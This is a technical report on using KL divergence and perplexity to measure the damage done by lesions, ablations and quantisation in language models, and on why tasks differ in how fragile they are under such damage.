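Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used KL divergence because they wanted to know how much a model's predictions changed, not how well it did on a task. They studied four models, including GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, that represent each token as a list of 768 numbers. They set these numbers to zero one at a time in the last four layers and averaged the KL divergence over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. A few of the numbers dominated the usual measure of similarity between tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a single number accounted for at least 99% of the average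 similarity. But the numbers that dominated similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the predictions most.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* used KL divergence as the criterion in an automated search for circuits. The search tests each connection between a model's parts in turn and permanently removes it if that raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. The connections that remain form the circuit. The paper found KL divergence the simplest and most robust metric on all its tasks except one based on the documentation of Python functions. On the name task, the search could recover heads from the known circuit without including any false ones.

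Li and Janson also measured damage by the distance from the intact model's predictions when they searched for the least harmful constant to replace a removed part. One of their reasons is statistical, since a text shows only one next token at each position, while the intact model gives a probability for every token.

In the first example, if P were the true distribution of the next token, the loss would rise by 0.34 nats 70% of the time and fall by 0.41 or 0.69 nats otherwise. Estimating the average rise of 0.085 nats with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 2,100 observed tokens at similar positions, whereas the KL divergence gives this average from one position.

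In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues ranked the parts of four models by synergy, which is roughly how much information a part provides only in combination with others. They removed the parts in order from most to least synergistic and, for comparison, in five random orders. KL divergence from the intact model rose faster with the synergy order than with the random ones.

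*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and labels some of them unimportant for a given input. It requires the KL divergence to stay small when any combination of these unimportant components is fully or partially lesioned. This is stricter than only testing the removal of all of them at once, because two components might cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, while removing just one would change it.

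### Change is not the same as harm

Unlike KL divergence, a model's loss depends on the token that actually comes next. If the next tokens really followed the intact model's probabilities, the average rise in loss after a lesion would be exactly KL(P‖Q). If they follow some other distribution, R, the average rise in loss is

KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P),

which is negative if the lesioned model is closer to the truth than the intact one.

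Suppose the true distribution in the first example is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The intact model is then overconfident in the first token, and the lesion reduces the loss by 0.18 nats. The KL divergence is still 0.085 because it depends only on P and Q. It is positive whenever the lesion changes the predictions, whereas the change in loss is positive when the lesion makes them worse and negative when it improves them.

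In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured both for one attention head in GPT-2 small. When the text reads "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come again. The head finds the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. McDougall and colleagues wanted to know how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains.

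They built a stripped version of the head that could only lower the logits of words which the model was already predicting and which had appeared before. They then compared two lesions of what the head writes directly to the output. One replaced it with the stripped version and the other with an average. The share explained is

1 − (change with the stripped version) / (change with the average).

If the stripped version does everything the head does, the share is 100%. The result depended on how they measured the change.

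| Measure of change, averaged over web text | Share of the head's effect explained |
|---|---|
| Change in loss | 82% |
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |

The plain change in loss gives the highest figure because errors in opposite directions cancel. Much of the error cancels because the head worsened the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improved. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. The average change in loss can therefore be close to zero even for a head that affects many predictions.

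This cancellation can't explain the gap between 45% and 76.9%, because absolute change in loss and KL divergence both prevent it. McDougall and colleagues point to cases where the correct token is very improbable. If a lesion lowers its probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, the loss on that token rises by 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The stripped version discards such effects because it acts only on words the model strongly predicts.

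The square law may also contribute, since it gives more weight to tokens on which the head has a large effect. The mechanism worked best on those tokens, explaining 88.1% on the 1% of tokens with the largest KL divergence.

These percentages have no obvious benchmark. McDougall and colleagues found that the same kind of lesion also explained more than half the KL divergence for many other heads, including ones that don't suppress copying. So 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if the figure for other heads were zero.

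The two measures can also give different results for paths through the model. The head affects the loss partly through later parts of the model, including a second head that suppresses copying. When McDougall and colleagues left the connection to this second head intact, the rise in loss from lesioning the indirect paths fell by about half, but the KL divergence hardly changed.

For circuit searches, Li and Janson prefer KL divergence because a circuit, a subset of the model's parts, can have a lower loss than the whole model. This can happen on one task if some parts reduce accuracy there but improve it on other tasks. A search guided by loss would then discard those parts, even though they affect the intact model's answers. No circuit can score lower than the intact model on KL divergence, because the intact model scores zero, which is the minimum.

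But KL divergence also includes changes to behaviour that serves no purpose. Li and Janson describe a model that finds a good solution and then adds noise that makes it neither better nor worse on average. Removing the source of the noise changes the predictions without changing the average loss. KL divergence alone therefore can't show whether a lesion did harm, so researchers testing for harm should also report the change in loss.

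### The choice of text and positions

KL divergence can be computed without a task, but its value depends on the text. A lesion that affects only arithmetic may produce an average KL divergence near zero on Wikipedia articles, where sums are rare. Measuring KL divergence on both task text and general text shows how much the lesion changes the model's predictions on the task and elsewhere.

The same change in logits also produces a smaller KL divergence on formulaic text, where the next token is predictable, than on text with many plausible continuations. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a lesion lowers the logit of one of them by 1. If both tokens started at 50%, the KL divergence is 0.12. If the lowered token started at 99%, the KL divergence is 0.007, or 17 times smaller.

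The choice of positions matters for the same reason. In the name task, researchers usually look at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to supply the name. An average over every position would include other predictions, such as whether "to" or "the" comes next, and could make a lesion of the name circuit seem to have little effect.

An average can also hide how unevenly the changes are spread. Suppose one lesion has a KL divergence of 2 nats at 1% of positions and 0.001 at the rest, and another has 0.021 everywhere. Both average about 0.021, but their medians are 0.001 and 0.021. The lesions would look alike if only the average were reported, and the first would seem to have done almost nothing if only the median were. Researchers should report the average with the median and a high percentile, such as the 99.5th in this example.

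Real effects can be this uneven. In *Copy Suppression*, the 5% of tokens on which the head had its largest effect accounted for half of its total reduction of the loss. A similar problem arises when researchers summarise many lesions instead of many positions. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one by zeroing 100 features in each, one at a time. The median KL divergences were close, and the models differed mostly at the 90th percentile, among the features with the largest effects.

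Studies also differ in where the text comes from. Timkey and van Schijndel used text written by people. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had the intact model write a response to each prompt, then gave that response to the lesioned model and averaged the KL divergence over the response, excluding the prompt.

If the intact model writes the text by sampling each token from its own probabilities, the KL divergences at all the positions add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the intact and lesioned models' distributions over whole responses. An average of 0.05 nats per token over 100 tokens then means a divergence of 5 nats for the response. This doesn't hold for text written by people, but such text is better for comparing lesions across models, because different intact models would write different responses.

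With either kind of text, the lesioned model continues from words it didn't generate, so the KL divergence doesn't capture how its errors compound. Measuring the divergence on the lesioned model's own text would include contexts that its mistakes created. But after a severe lesion, this divergence would mostly show how the two models continue gibberish.

### Rounding errors and negative values

KL divergence is never negative, but software sometimes returns negative values because of rounding. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three significant digits, and KL divergence is the small amount left after larger positive and negative terms mostly cancel. In the second example, 0.0206 and −0.0194 leave 0.0011, so a 1% error in the first term changes the result by 18%.

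In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested PyTorch's standard functions. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by storing its weights in 8 bits, which hardly changes its predictions, and measured the KL divergence from the original on 16,384 tokens. For two compression methods, PyTorch's usual function gave averages 19.0% and 4.4% too low and returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens.

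Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, hides the most visible errors without correcting them, and it leaves the many wrong values that are positive. Even a corrected version of the function gave averages that were 16.5% and 4.4% too high, because the probabilities had lost precision before they were passed to it. The errors disappeared only when Yang and colleagues calculated the KL divergence directly from the logits, using a formula in which every term is positive or zero.

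Rounding error affects large lesions much less, since their KL divergence is far greater than the error. It matters most when a study ranks many small changes. Yang and colleagues compressed one of the model's 28 layers at a time, which caused true KL divergences of 0.00004 to 0.00026. In 16-bit precision, PyTorch's function returned a negative average for 24 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order.

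They found similar errors in circuit searches, which lesion one connection at a time. In three tests on GPT-2 models with 32-bit precision, the score was negative or wrong by more than 10% for 19%, 46% and 59% of the connections. Nearly all the errors were in tiny scores, so the 1,000 most important connections stayed the same. In GPT-2 medium with 16-bit precision, only 38% of the top 1,000 were correct. A search that keeps only the strongest connections is therefore fairly safe in 32-bit precision, but one with a very low threshold may keep or discard connections because of rounding.

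The way the software averages can also change the reported KL divergence. With PyTorch's default setting and 16-bit precision, the reported KL divergence to an 8-bit copy of a model ranged from 0% to 58% of the true value, depending on how many positions the researchers processed at once.

Even with correct arithmetic, the KL divergence between two runs of the same model can be above zero. Yang and colleagues compared a model that processed a whole text at once with the same model working token by token and reusing stored results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the true KL divergence between the two runs was 0.0011, about the same as in the second example. In 32-bit precision it was less than a billionth. Researchers can measure this noise floor by running the intact model twice, once in the way that produced P and once in the way they run the lesioned model, and calculating the KL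 divergence between the two runs. A lesion with a KL divergence no larger than that may have had no effect.

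## Does equal KL divergence mean equal damage to every task?

KL divergence puts all lesions on one scale, whether they remove a layer or add noise to the weights. Ideally, two lesions with the same KL divergence would also do the same harm to every task. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from research on compression, where engineers store a model's weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or delete some of them. Compression damages the model slightly in many places at once, much as a random lesion does, although engineers don't intend to disable anything.

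### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with the originals and counted flips, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six quantisation methods changed accuracy by at most about 2 points on seven benchmarks, but all except the mildest flipped many answers, up to 13.6%. Removing the last layers of Llama-2-13B hardly changed its accuracy on MMLU, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

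Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel. This is odd because, on a four-option question, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama-2-70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression disturbs the probabilities roughly as noise would, so it mostly changes answers with a small gap, which are more often wrong. One 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

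Suppose the intact model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If a third of the 53 become right, the model gains 18 correct answers, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points although 48 answers switched between right and wrong. In practice more than a third become right, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half do, accuracy falls by about 0.4 points.

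KL divergence detects this hidden damage. Its rank correlation with flips on MMLU was 0.981, so compressed models with higher KL divergence nearly always had more changed answers. But Dutta and colleagues calculated KL divergence on the tasks' own answer options. This correlation also compares models on a single task, so we can't infer from it how many answers the same KL divergence would flip on a different task.

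The same compression can flip a very different share of answers on different tasks. One 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Among tasks with written answers, compression flipped 12–30% on GSM8K and 2–4% on TriviaQA, whose trivia questions the models mostly got right.

### The same noise on five kinds of task

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that addresses the question more directly. They added random noise to the weights of six models, in proportion to the spread of each weight matrix, and increased it in steps. At each step they measured the KL divergence from the intact model and the accuracy on five kinds of task:

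- reasoning (ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA)
- knowledge (MMLU and TriviaQA)
- mathematics (GSM8K and MATH)
- code (HumanEval and MBPP)
- retrieval (NeedleBench, where the model has to find information in a long text).

All six models kept their intact accuracy when KL divergence was below 0.01 nats. Above that, the divergence at which accuracy began to fall depended on the model and the kind of task. Retrieval was the most robust, and mathematics and code were the most sensitive.

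Equal KL divergence therefore doesn't mean equal damage to every task. The same noisy model did all five kinds of task, so the overall strength of the damage can't explain why accuracy fell more on some than on others.

The order of the tasks is weak evidence of where the model computes them, because the noise affected weights throughout the model. Answer format and chance levels probably explain part of the order, since mathematics and code require long written answers and the reasoning tests are multiple choice.

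### How much accuracy does a given KL divergence cost?

For mild damage, Helcig and colleagues use the approximation

share of the intact score that remains ≈ 1 − α × KL,

where α is a constant that they estimate for each model from a single compressed version. With stronger damage, the relationship stops being linear and differs between tasks.

The table shows their measurements for two compression methods, QTIP and YAQA, with α calculated here from each row.

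| Model | Compression | KL divergence | Average share of score kept | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP, 4 bits | 0.0172 | 97.94% | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP, 3 bits | 0.0510 | 96.00% | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | QTIP, 4 bits | 0.0244 | 99.9% | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | YAQA, 4 bits | 0.0150 | 99.5% | 0.33 |

With an α of 1.20, a model would lose 1.2% of its score at a KL divergence of 0.01. Helcig and colleagues note that an unchanged model's scores vary by about 1% between runs when it samples its answers. The finding that accuracy is preserved below 0.01 therefore means that any loss was too small to detect. A change to the model can also affect other measures before it affects accuracy. A version of Qwen3-8B with an average of 4.72 bits per weight did as well as the original on GSM8K, but wrote 2.2% more text while reasoning.

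The larger model lost much less at a similar KL divergence. Its two values of α are imprecise because the losses used to calculate them are smaller than the variation between runs, but both are far below the 8B model's. A KL divergence of 0.02 can therefore correspond to different amounts of damage in different models.

An average over tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them. When Helcig and colleagues stored all the compressed layers of Qwen3-8B in 4 bits, its accuracy on MMLU with written reasoning fell from 71.2% to 60.0%. The other six scores changed by less than 2 points, including the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In Qwen3-32B, the same treatment lowered the MMLU score by only 0.9 points. The large drop may therefore come from how the smaller model wrote its MMLU answers rather than from a loss of knowledge. Either way, a single KL divergence for the whole model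 could not have predicted the drop.

### Setting lesions to the same strength

KL divergence is still useful for making lesions in different places equally strong overall. Suppose that silencing ten attention heads in early layers reduces above-chance retention on arithmetic to 0.4, while silencing ten heads in late layers reduces it only to 0.8. The early heads may matter more for arithmetic, or silencing them may simply disturb all the model's predictions more. Wang and Bagci dealt with this problem by matching doses on a separate set of questions. Matching on KL divergence needs no questions at all:

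1. **Choose a reference text** before testing any task. It should be general text that contains none of the test items. Record the intact model's probabilities at a fixed set of positions.
2. **Choose a target.** Judging by the noise experiment, a KL divergence well below 0.01 may do too little harm to measure, while a very high one will leave most tasks at chance. Several targets, such as 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, make floor and ceiling effects easier to see.
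3. **Adjust each lesion until it reaches the target.** For small lesions, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength. If reducing the output of the chosen heads by 20% gives a KL divergence of 0.005 and the target is 0.03, the next value to try is 20% × √(0.03/0.005), or about 49%.
4. **Measure the KL divergence again on new text.** This shows whether the lesions are equally strong beyond the sample used to adjust them.
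5. **Test every task under every lesion** and calculate above-chance retention.

The results might look like this for two lesions that both have a KL divergence of 0.1:

| Task | Retention, early heads | Retention, late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| History | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The first comparison should be between the two lesions on the same task, because the format, the chance level and the intact model's margins are then identical. Arithmetic lost more from the early lesion, and history lost more from the late one. Neither a stronger lesion nor a more fragile task would produce this pattern by itself. If both tasks had lost more from the early lesion, that lesion might just do more harm for the same KL divergence.

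Some lesions can't reach the target KL divergence. Silencing a single head completely may give only 0.004, so the researcher would have to lower the target for all lesions or silence more heads together. To match the target with a whole layer, the researcher can scale down the layer's output instead of removing it.

### General text or the task's own prompts?

Matching KL divergence on general text can miss damage to rare but important tokens. Suppose one token in 2,000 in the reference text is the result of a calculation. A lesion that causes a KL divergence of 5 nats at those tokens and none elsewhere has an average of 0.0025 nats. This is well below the 0.01 at which accuracy began to fall in the noise experiment, yet the model might get every calculation wrong. That threshold comes from noise spread over the whole model, so a targeted lesion below it could still be harmful.

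The mix of text used to measure KL divergence also affects how strong a lesion appears. Suppose a lesion has a KL divergence of 0.2 on mathematical text and 0.002 on everything else. Its average is 0.012 if 5% of the reference text is mathematical and 0.101 if half of it is. To reduce the second average to 0.012, a researcher would have to weaken the lesion to about a third of its strength, and it would then harm arithmetic much less. Repeating the matching with a second reference text would show how much the results depend on the choice of text.

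Researchers could avoid both problems by measuring KL divergence on each task's own prompts, but then the same lesion can have a different KL divergence on each task. Suppose a lesion has a KL divergence of 0.3 on arithmetic prompts and 0.03 on history prompts. To lower the arithmetic value to 0.03, researchers would have to apply the lesion at about a third of the strength on arithmetic prompts. If the lesion is selective for arithmetic, this adjustment removes much of the effect the experiment was meant to find.

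Even equal KL divergence on the prompts doesn't guarantee equal drops in accuracy. For example, a lesion might lower the probability of the correct answer from 55% to 45% on one two-choice item and from 95% to about 89% on another. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats in both cases, but the model's answer changes only on the first item. A task with many narrow margins would therefore lose more accuracy than one with wide margins.

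It makes more sense to match lesions by their KL divergence on general text, then report their KL divergence on each task's prompts as an outcome. If two lesions have the same KL divergence on general text but one has five times as much as the other on arithmetic prompts, that lesion's effect is more concentrated on arithmetic. Comparing the two lesions on the same prompts also mostly avoids the problem that some prompts have more predictable continuations than others.

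### Different changes with the same KL divergence

Two lesions with the same KL divergence can change the predictions in different ways. Helcig and colleagues also measured the overlap between the intact and the compressed model's probabilities, which they call the expected acceptance rate. They take the smaller of each token's two probabilities and add these up over all tokens. If a lesion changes the probabilities of three tokens from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. The overlap is the highest possible chance that the two models sample the same token.

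They compared many compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B on these measures, using only the ten tokens most probable in the intact model. One version stored every compressed layer in 5 bits and had a KL divergence of 0.0068 and an overlap of 96.4%. Another used a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit layers and had almost the same KL divergence, 0.0069, but an overlap of 98.4%. The first version therefore fell short of perfect overlap by more than twice as much as the second.

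This may be because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, while the loss of overlap grows in proportion to the change. Many small changes can then give the same total KL divergence as a few large ones but reduce the overlap more. In a lesion study, the few large changes may do more harm if they fall on the tokens that decide an answer. Reporting the overlap as well would help to tell such lesions apart.

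Neither measure depends on what the tokens mean. Helcig and colleagues fed text written by the intact Qwen3-8B to a compressed version with a KL divergence of 0.0023. The two models' most probable tokens differed at 1.9% of 6,531 positions. The differences were mostly in punctuation or the choice of a synonym, and the researchers found no factual errors. A lesion that changed the numbers in a calculation could have the same KL divergence but would do far more harm.

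### When is perplexity enough?

Perplexity is an alternative to KL divergence that takes less computation, because it needs only the probability of the token that actually comes next. It is e raised to the average loss per token. If the text follows the intact model's own probabilities, a lesion raises the logarithm of perplexity by the KL divergence on average.

Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, compared KL divergence with perplexity in an experiment that resembles a lesion study in reverse. They replaced layers of DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, small models trained to imitate the larger BERT and GPT-2, with the corresponding layers of the larger model. Each small model has six layers, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Across these, KL divergence from the larger model and perplexity on Wikipedia text had a correlation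 of 0.981 for DistilBERT and 0.955 for DistilGPT2.

A correlation this high means perplexity would usually be enough to separate mild from severe damage. It doesn't show that perplexity can rank lesions of nearly equal strength, because the 64 models ranged from the small model to the full large one, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

Low perplexity also didn't guarantee the best accuracy. In three larger models (4 to 8 billion parameters), Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced layers one at a time in 200 random orders, from first to last, and from last to first. Replacing them from last to first gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text over the whole sequence of replacements, but the best random order gave clearly higher accuracy on the tasks.

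Kangaslahti and colleagues then chose each new layer to replace by the lowest KL divergence on 64 samples of mixed text. Judged by task accuracy, this beat all 200 random orders in two of the models and all but one in the third. A search guided by perplexity might do nearly as well, because the two measures agreed closely in the small models. KL divergence was not always reliable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the method worked poorly until they made it replace the first layer first.

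Perplexity is a particularly poor measure of small lesions. Dutta and colleagues found that quantisation raised the log-probabilities of some tokens and lowered others, as if it had added symmetric noise, so most of the changes cancelled in the average. On text that follows the intact model's probabilities, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats means that the changes in log-probability have a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats, while the average log-probability falls by only 0.01 nats.

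For small lesions, the standard deviation of the change in loss per token is about √(2 × KL), so using perplexity to estimate the average rise in loss with a standard error of 10% of that rise takes roughly 200/KL tokens. That is 2,000 tokens at a KL divergence of 0.1, 20,000 at 0.01 and 200,000 at 0.001. Measuring KL divergence directly also requires a good sample of text, because it varies between positions, but it avoids the noise from which token happened to come next.

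Using perplexity instead of KL divergence mainly saves storage. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so storing all its probabilities at 100,000 positions in 32-bit precision takes about 51 gigabytes, whereas perplexity needs one number per position. Researchers can avoid storing the probabilities by running the intact and lesioned models side by side, but then they have to run the intact model again for every lesion.

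Perplexity is therefore enough for a first ranking of many lesions that differ widely in strength. KL divergence is better for matching lesions in strength, especially small ones. It is also safer when a lesion might improve some predictions.

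## How much of a drop would damage anywhere have caused?

Researchers can compare two lesions of equal overall strength by their effects on the same task. Often, though, they want to compare two tasks under one lesion, and the task with the larger loss may just be easier to disrupt, wherever the damage is. To rule this out, they need to know how much each task would have lost from unspecific damage of the same strength. Wang and Bagci tested such damage on 16 tasks and found that the tasks failed in much the same order under most kinds of damage.

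### Eight models, seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci tested eight models from 2024 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters: four sizes of Qwen2.5 and one each from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. They damaged the models randomly in four ways (adding noise to weights, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers) and also applied three compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT delete weights, and GPTQ stores weights with fewer bits. All three methods use sample text to limit the harm, so their damage is not random.

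The tasks included sums of two to four numbers, capital cities, copying a nonsense word, looking up a code in the prompt, and ten sets of questions from existing benchmarks. The models answered 300 items per task in four formats:

- choosing, where the candidate with the highest log-probability counts as the answer
- a bare answer, which the model writes without any template
- JSON, a common data format, where the answer has to stand inside fixed brackets and quotation marks
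- writing the answer twice, separated by a comma.

This gives 64 combinations of task and format. By default, scoring was strict, so a broken template counted as an error.

Wang and Bagci preregistered most of the study, writing down their predictions and pass marks in advance. This makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The protection is weaker for some later tests, which used model outputs that Wang and Bagci had already collected.

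### One strength per lesion, one fragility per task

Wang and Bagci model above-chance retention as exp(−n × h), where each dose has one strength, h, and each task has one fragility, n, per answer format. Doubling every n and halving every h gives the same retention, so only ratios between fragilities are meaningful. Wang and Bagci therefore scale the fragilities to a geometric mean of 1.

At any dose, the retention of a task with n = 2 is the fourth power of the retention of a task with n = 0.5. If the robust task (n = 0.5) retains 0.90, the fragile one (n = 2) retains 0.66. The formula also implies that the ranking of two tasks can't reverse as the damage grows, because the dose affects both through the same h.

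Wang and Bagci split the logarithm of each fragility into a task effect and a format effect. The sum of the two effects explained a median of 89% of the variance under random damage. So a format that doubles the fragility of arithmetic roughly doubles the fragility of history too.

They then correlated the task effects between different kinds of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between two kinds of random damage was 0.90. Compression correlated with random damage at 0.875, even though compression methods select what to remove. This correlation was still 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, so a few extreme tasks did not produce it by themselves. When the task labels were shuffled, the correlation exceeded 0.18 in only 5% of cases.

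The order depends somewhat on the kind of damage. One set of fragilities for all seven kinds explained 72–82% of the variance in log retention, while a separate set for each kind explained 84–91%.

### What makes a task fragile?

The answer margin predicts robustness better than intact accuracy does, and it also accounts for more of the agreement between models. When Wang and Bagci removed the part of each task effect that the margin predicts, the median correlation between models fell from 0.946 to 0.678. Removing the part that intact accuracy predicts lowered it only to 0.921. Much of the agreement therefore reflects which tasks the models answer with wide margins.

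If damage acts as noise in the margins, retention depends only on μ/σ(d), the ratio of a task's typical margin to the size of the noise. But in the fragility model, the negative logarithm of retention is a product of one number for the task and one for the dose. A function of a ratio can only split into such a product if it is a power law, so

n ∝ μ^(−β) and h ∝ σ^β.

The median β in the data was 1.95, so halving the margin makes a task almost four times as fragile. This is a rough guide, because the estimates for single models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 and normally distributed noise doesn't give an exact power law.

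Among facts, those with rare answers tended to fail first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer occurs in a large public collection of training text. The rank correlation between this count and an item's survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions, but 0.08 for codes that the model could read in the prompt. Two knowledge tests with the same format can therefore differ in fragility because one has more rare answers.

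Task format had the largest effect. The table gives each format's fragility relative to choosing an answer, and the retention it would have if damage left retention at 0.80 when the model only had to choose.

| Format | Random damage | Compression | Random damage, only content scored | Retention under random damage, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
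| JSON | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.64 | 0.57 |
| Answer written twice | 8 | 6.5 | 1.93 | 0.17 |

The same damage to the same knowledge can leave a retention of 0.80 or 0.17, depending on the answer format. Most of the difference comes from the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the last format broke the template, and 79% of those answers still contained the correct answer. JSON isn't the most fragile format, even though it has more template tokens to get wrong, and none of the four explanations that Wang and Bagci tested fully accounts for this.

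The difference in robustness between choosing an option and writing a bare answer is less certain. When a model writes an option letter, Wang and Bagci subtract the same chance level as when it chooses. When chance is set to zero for all written answers, choosing is more robust in only five of the eight models.

### Where the order breaks down

Wang and Bagci single out four failed tests as limits on their claims. One involved the change of chance level just described. In another, their errors in predicting accuracy after compression slightly exceeded the 0.10 threshold they had set.

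Under GPTQ quantization, the ranking of tasks by fragility in one model hardly agreed with the ranking in another (the median correlation was 0.095 over six pairs of models), although it still agreed with the same model's ranking under random damage. Researchers therefore can't assume that task fragilities measured in one model apply to another for every kind of damage.

The order of tasks by fragility also did not hold for long answers. Wang and Bagci tested mathematical reasoning, code, instruction following and function calling in four models, and compared each task's position under noise with its position under Wanda. In 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%), the two positions were within 25 percentile points of each other, short of the 75% they had required. GSM8K became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. A fragility value for GSM8K measured with one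 kind of lesion could therefore be wrong for another, and GSM8K is one of the tasks that lesion studies use most.

### Published rankings, recalculated

Wang and Bagci reviewed 20 studies of damaged models and recalculated 13 published rankings from them, most of which weakened or reversed. The recalculations rely on their own reading of the original papers, which covered only the pages that compare tasks. The values they read from figures are typically off by one or two points.

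The reversal between GSM8K and MMLU is easy to check against the original numbers tabulated in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). Du, Tian and colleagues put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between a problem and the question about it. The table here shows the effect on Mistral-7B, with above-chance losses calculated for this report.

| Task | Intact accuracy | Loss at 15,000 tokens | Loss at 30,000 tokens | Above-chance loss at 15,000 | Above-chance loss at 30,000 |
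|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.6% | 28.9 points | 34.2 points | 41% | 48% |
| MMLU | 54.1% | 16.9 points | 20.3 points | 58% | 70% |

At 30,000 tokens, part of the loss on MMLU may have come from failing to find the problem, because the model could recite only 68.5% of the problems exactly. At 15,000 tokens it could recite nearly all of them, and MMLU still lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy than GSM8K did. The size of the gap is less certain, because with 30,000 tokens of blank space instead of essays, the above-chance losses were 43% on GSM8K and 48% on MMLU. The GSM8K prompts also included worked steps of the solution, so this version is weak evidence of how fragile mathematical reasoning is.

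In another case, task format did not explain which tasks lost the most accuracy. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from Llama-2-70B (2023) and briefly retrained it. In Wang and Bagci's reading, removing 20% of the layers cut accuracy on GSM8K from 50.0% to 10.6%, while accuracy on MMLU held up. Gromov and colleagues considered whether deeper layers serve reasoning or whether the model needs them whenever it writes many tokens. They had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU, and accuracy still held up. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, declined as soon as they removed any layers.

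They conclude that the deeper layers are probably necessary for reasoning, and *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* draws a similar conclusion from losses on GSM8K. The written version of MMLU makes long answers an unlikely cause, but GSM8K and HellaSwag could still be more fragile than MMLU under any damage. To test this, researchers would have to damage the model elsewhere until accuracy on HellaSwag fell equally far, and see whether accuracy on MMLU still held up.

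Shrestha and colleagues compared classification with generation after removing layers, and their result falls between these cases. Wang and Bagci calculate that correcting for chance shrinks the gap in retention between the two from 0.27–0.40 to 0.06–0.25.

### Subtracting the expected loss

Suppose a lesion does only nonspecific damage, with a strength of 0.3. A task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps exp(−0.5 × 0.3) = 86% of its above-chance accuracy, and a task with a fragility of 2 keeps exp(−2 × 0.3) = 55%. The second task loses about three times as large a share as the first, although the damage is specific to neither. A larger loss on one task is therefore not evidence that the ability it tests is located at the lesion site, even after correcting for chance and intact accuracy.

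Wang and Bagci did not apply their fragilities to targeted lesions. But the method they used to predict accuracy after compression suggests a way to do so:

1. **Measure the fragilities.** Damage the model at random, at several doses, with the same kind of lesion as the targeted one. Estimate n for each task in each format.
2. **Estimate the strength of the targeted lesion** from calibration tasks that are not under study. If L is the negative logarithm of retention on a calibration task, the least-squares estimate is h = Σ nL / Σ n².
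3. **Predict each remaining task's accuracy** as g + (a − g) × exp(−n × h), where a is the intact accuracy and g the chance level.
4. **Find out how accurate such predictions are** by repeating steps 2 and 3 for new random lesions of about the same strength.

A loss is evidence that the targeted parts matter especially for the task only if it exceeds the prediction by more than losses from random lesions usually do.

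For example, suppose four calibration tasks have fragilities of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0, and keep 0.86, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.55 of their above-chance accuracy after a targeted lesion. The estimated strength is 0.30. The results for two other tasks might be:

| Task | Fragility | Expected retention | Observed retention | Unexplained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, written answer | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
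| History, multiple choice | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Arithmetic lost more of its above-chance accuracy than history did, but nearly all of that loss would be expected from damage anywhere in the model. The evidence is for a specific effect on history.

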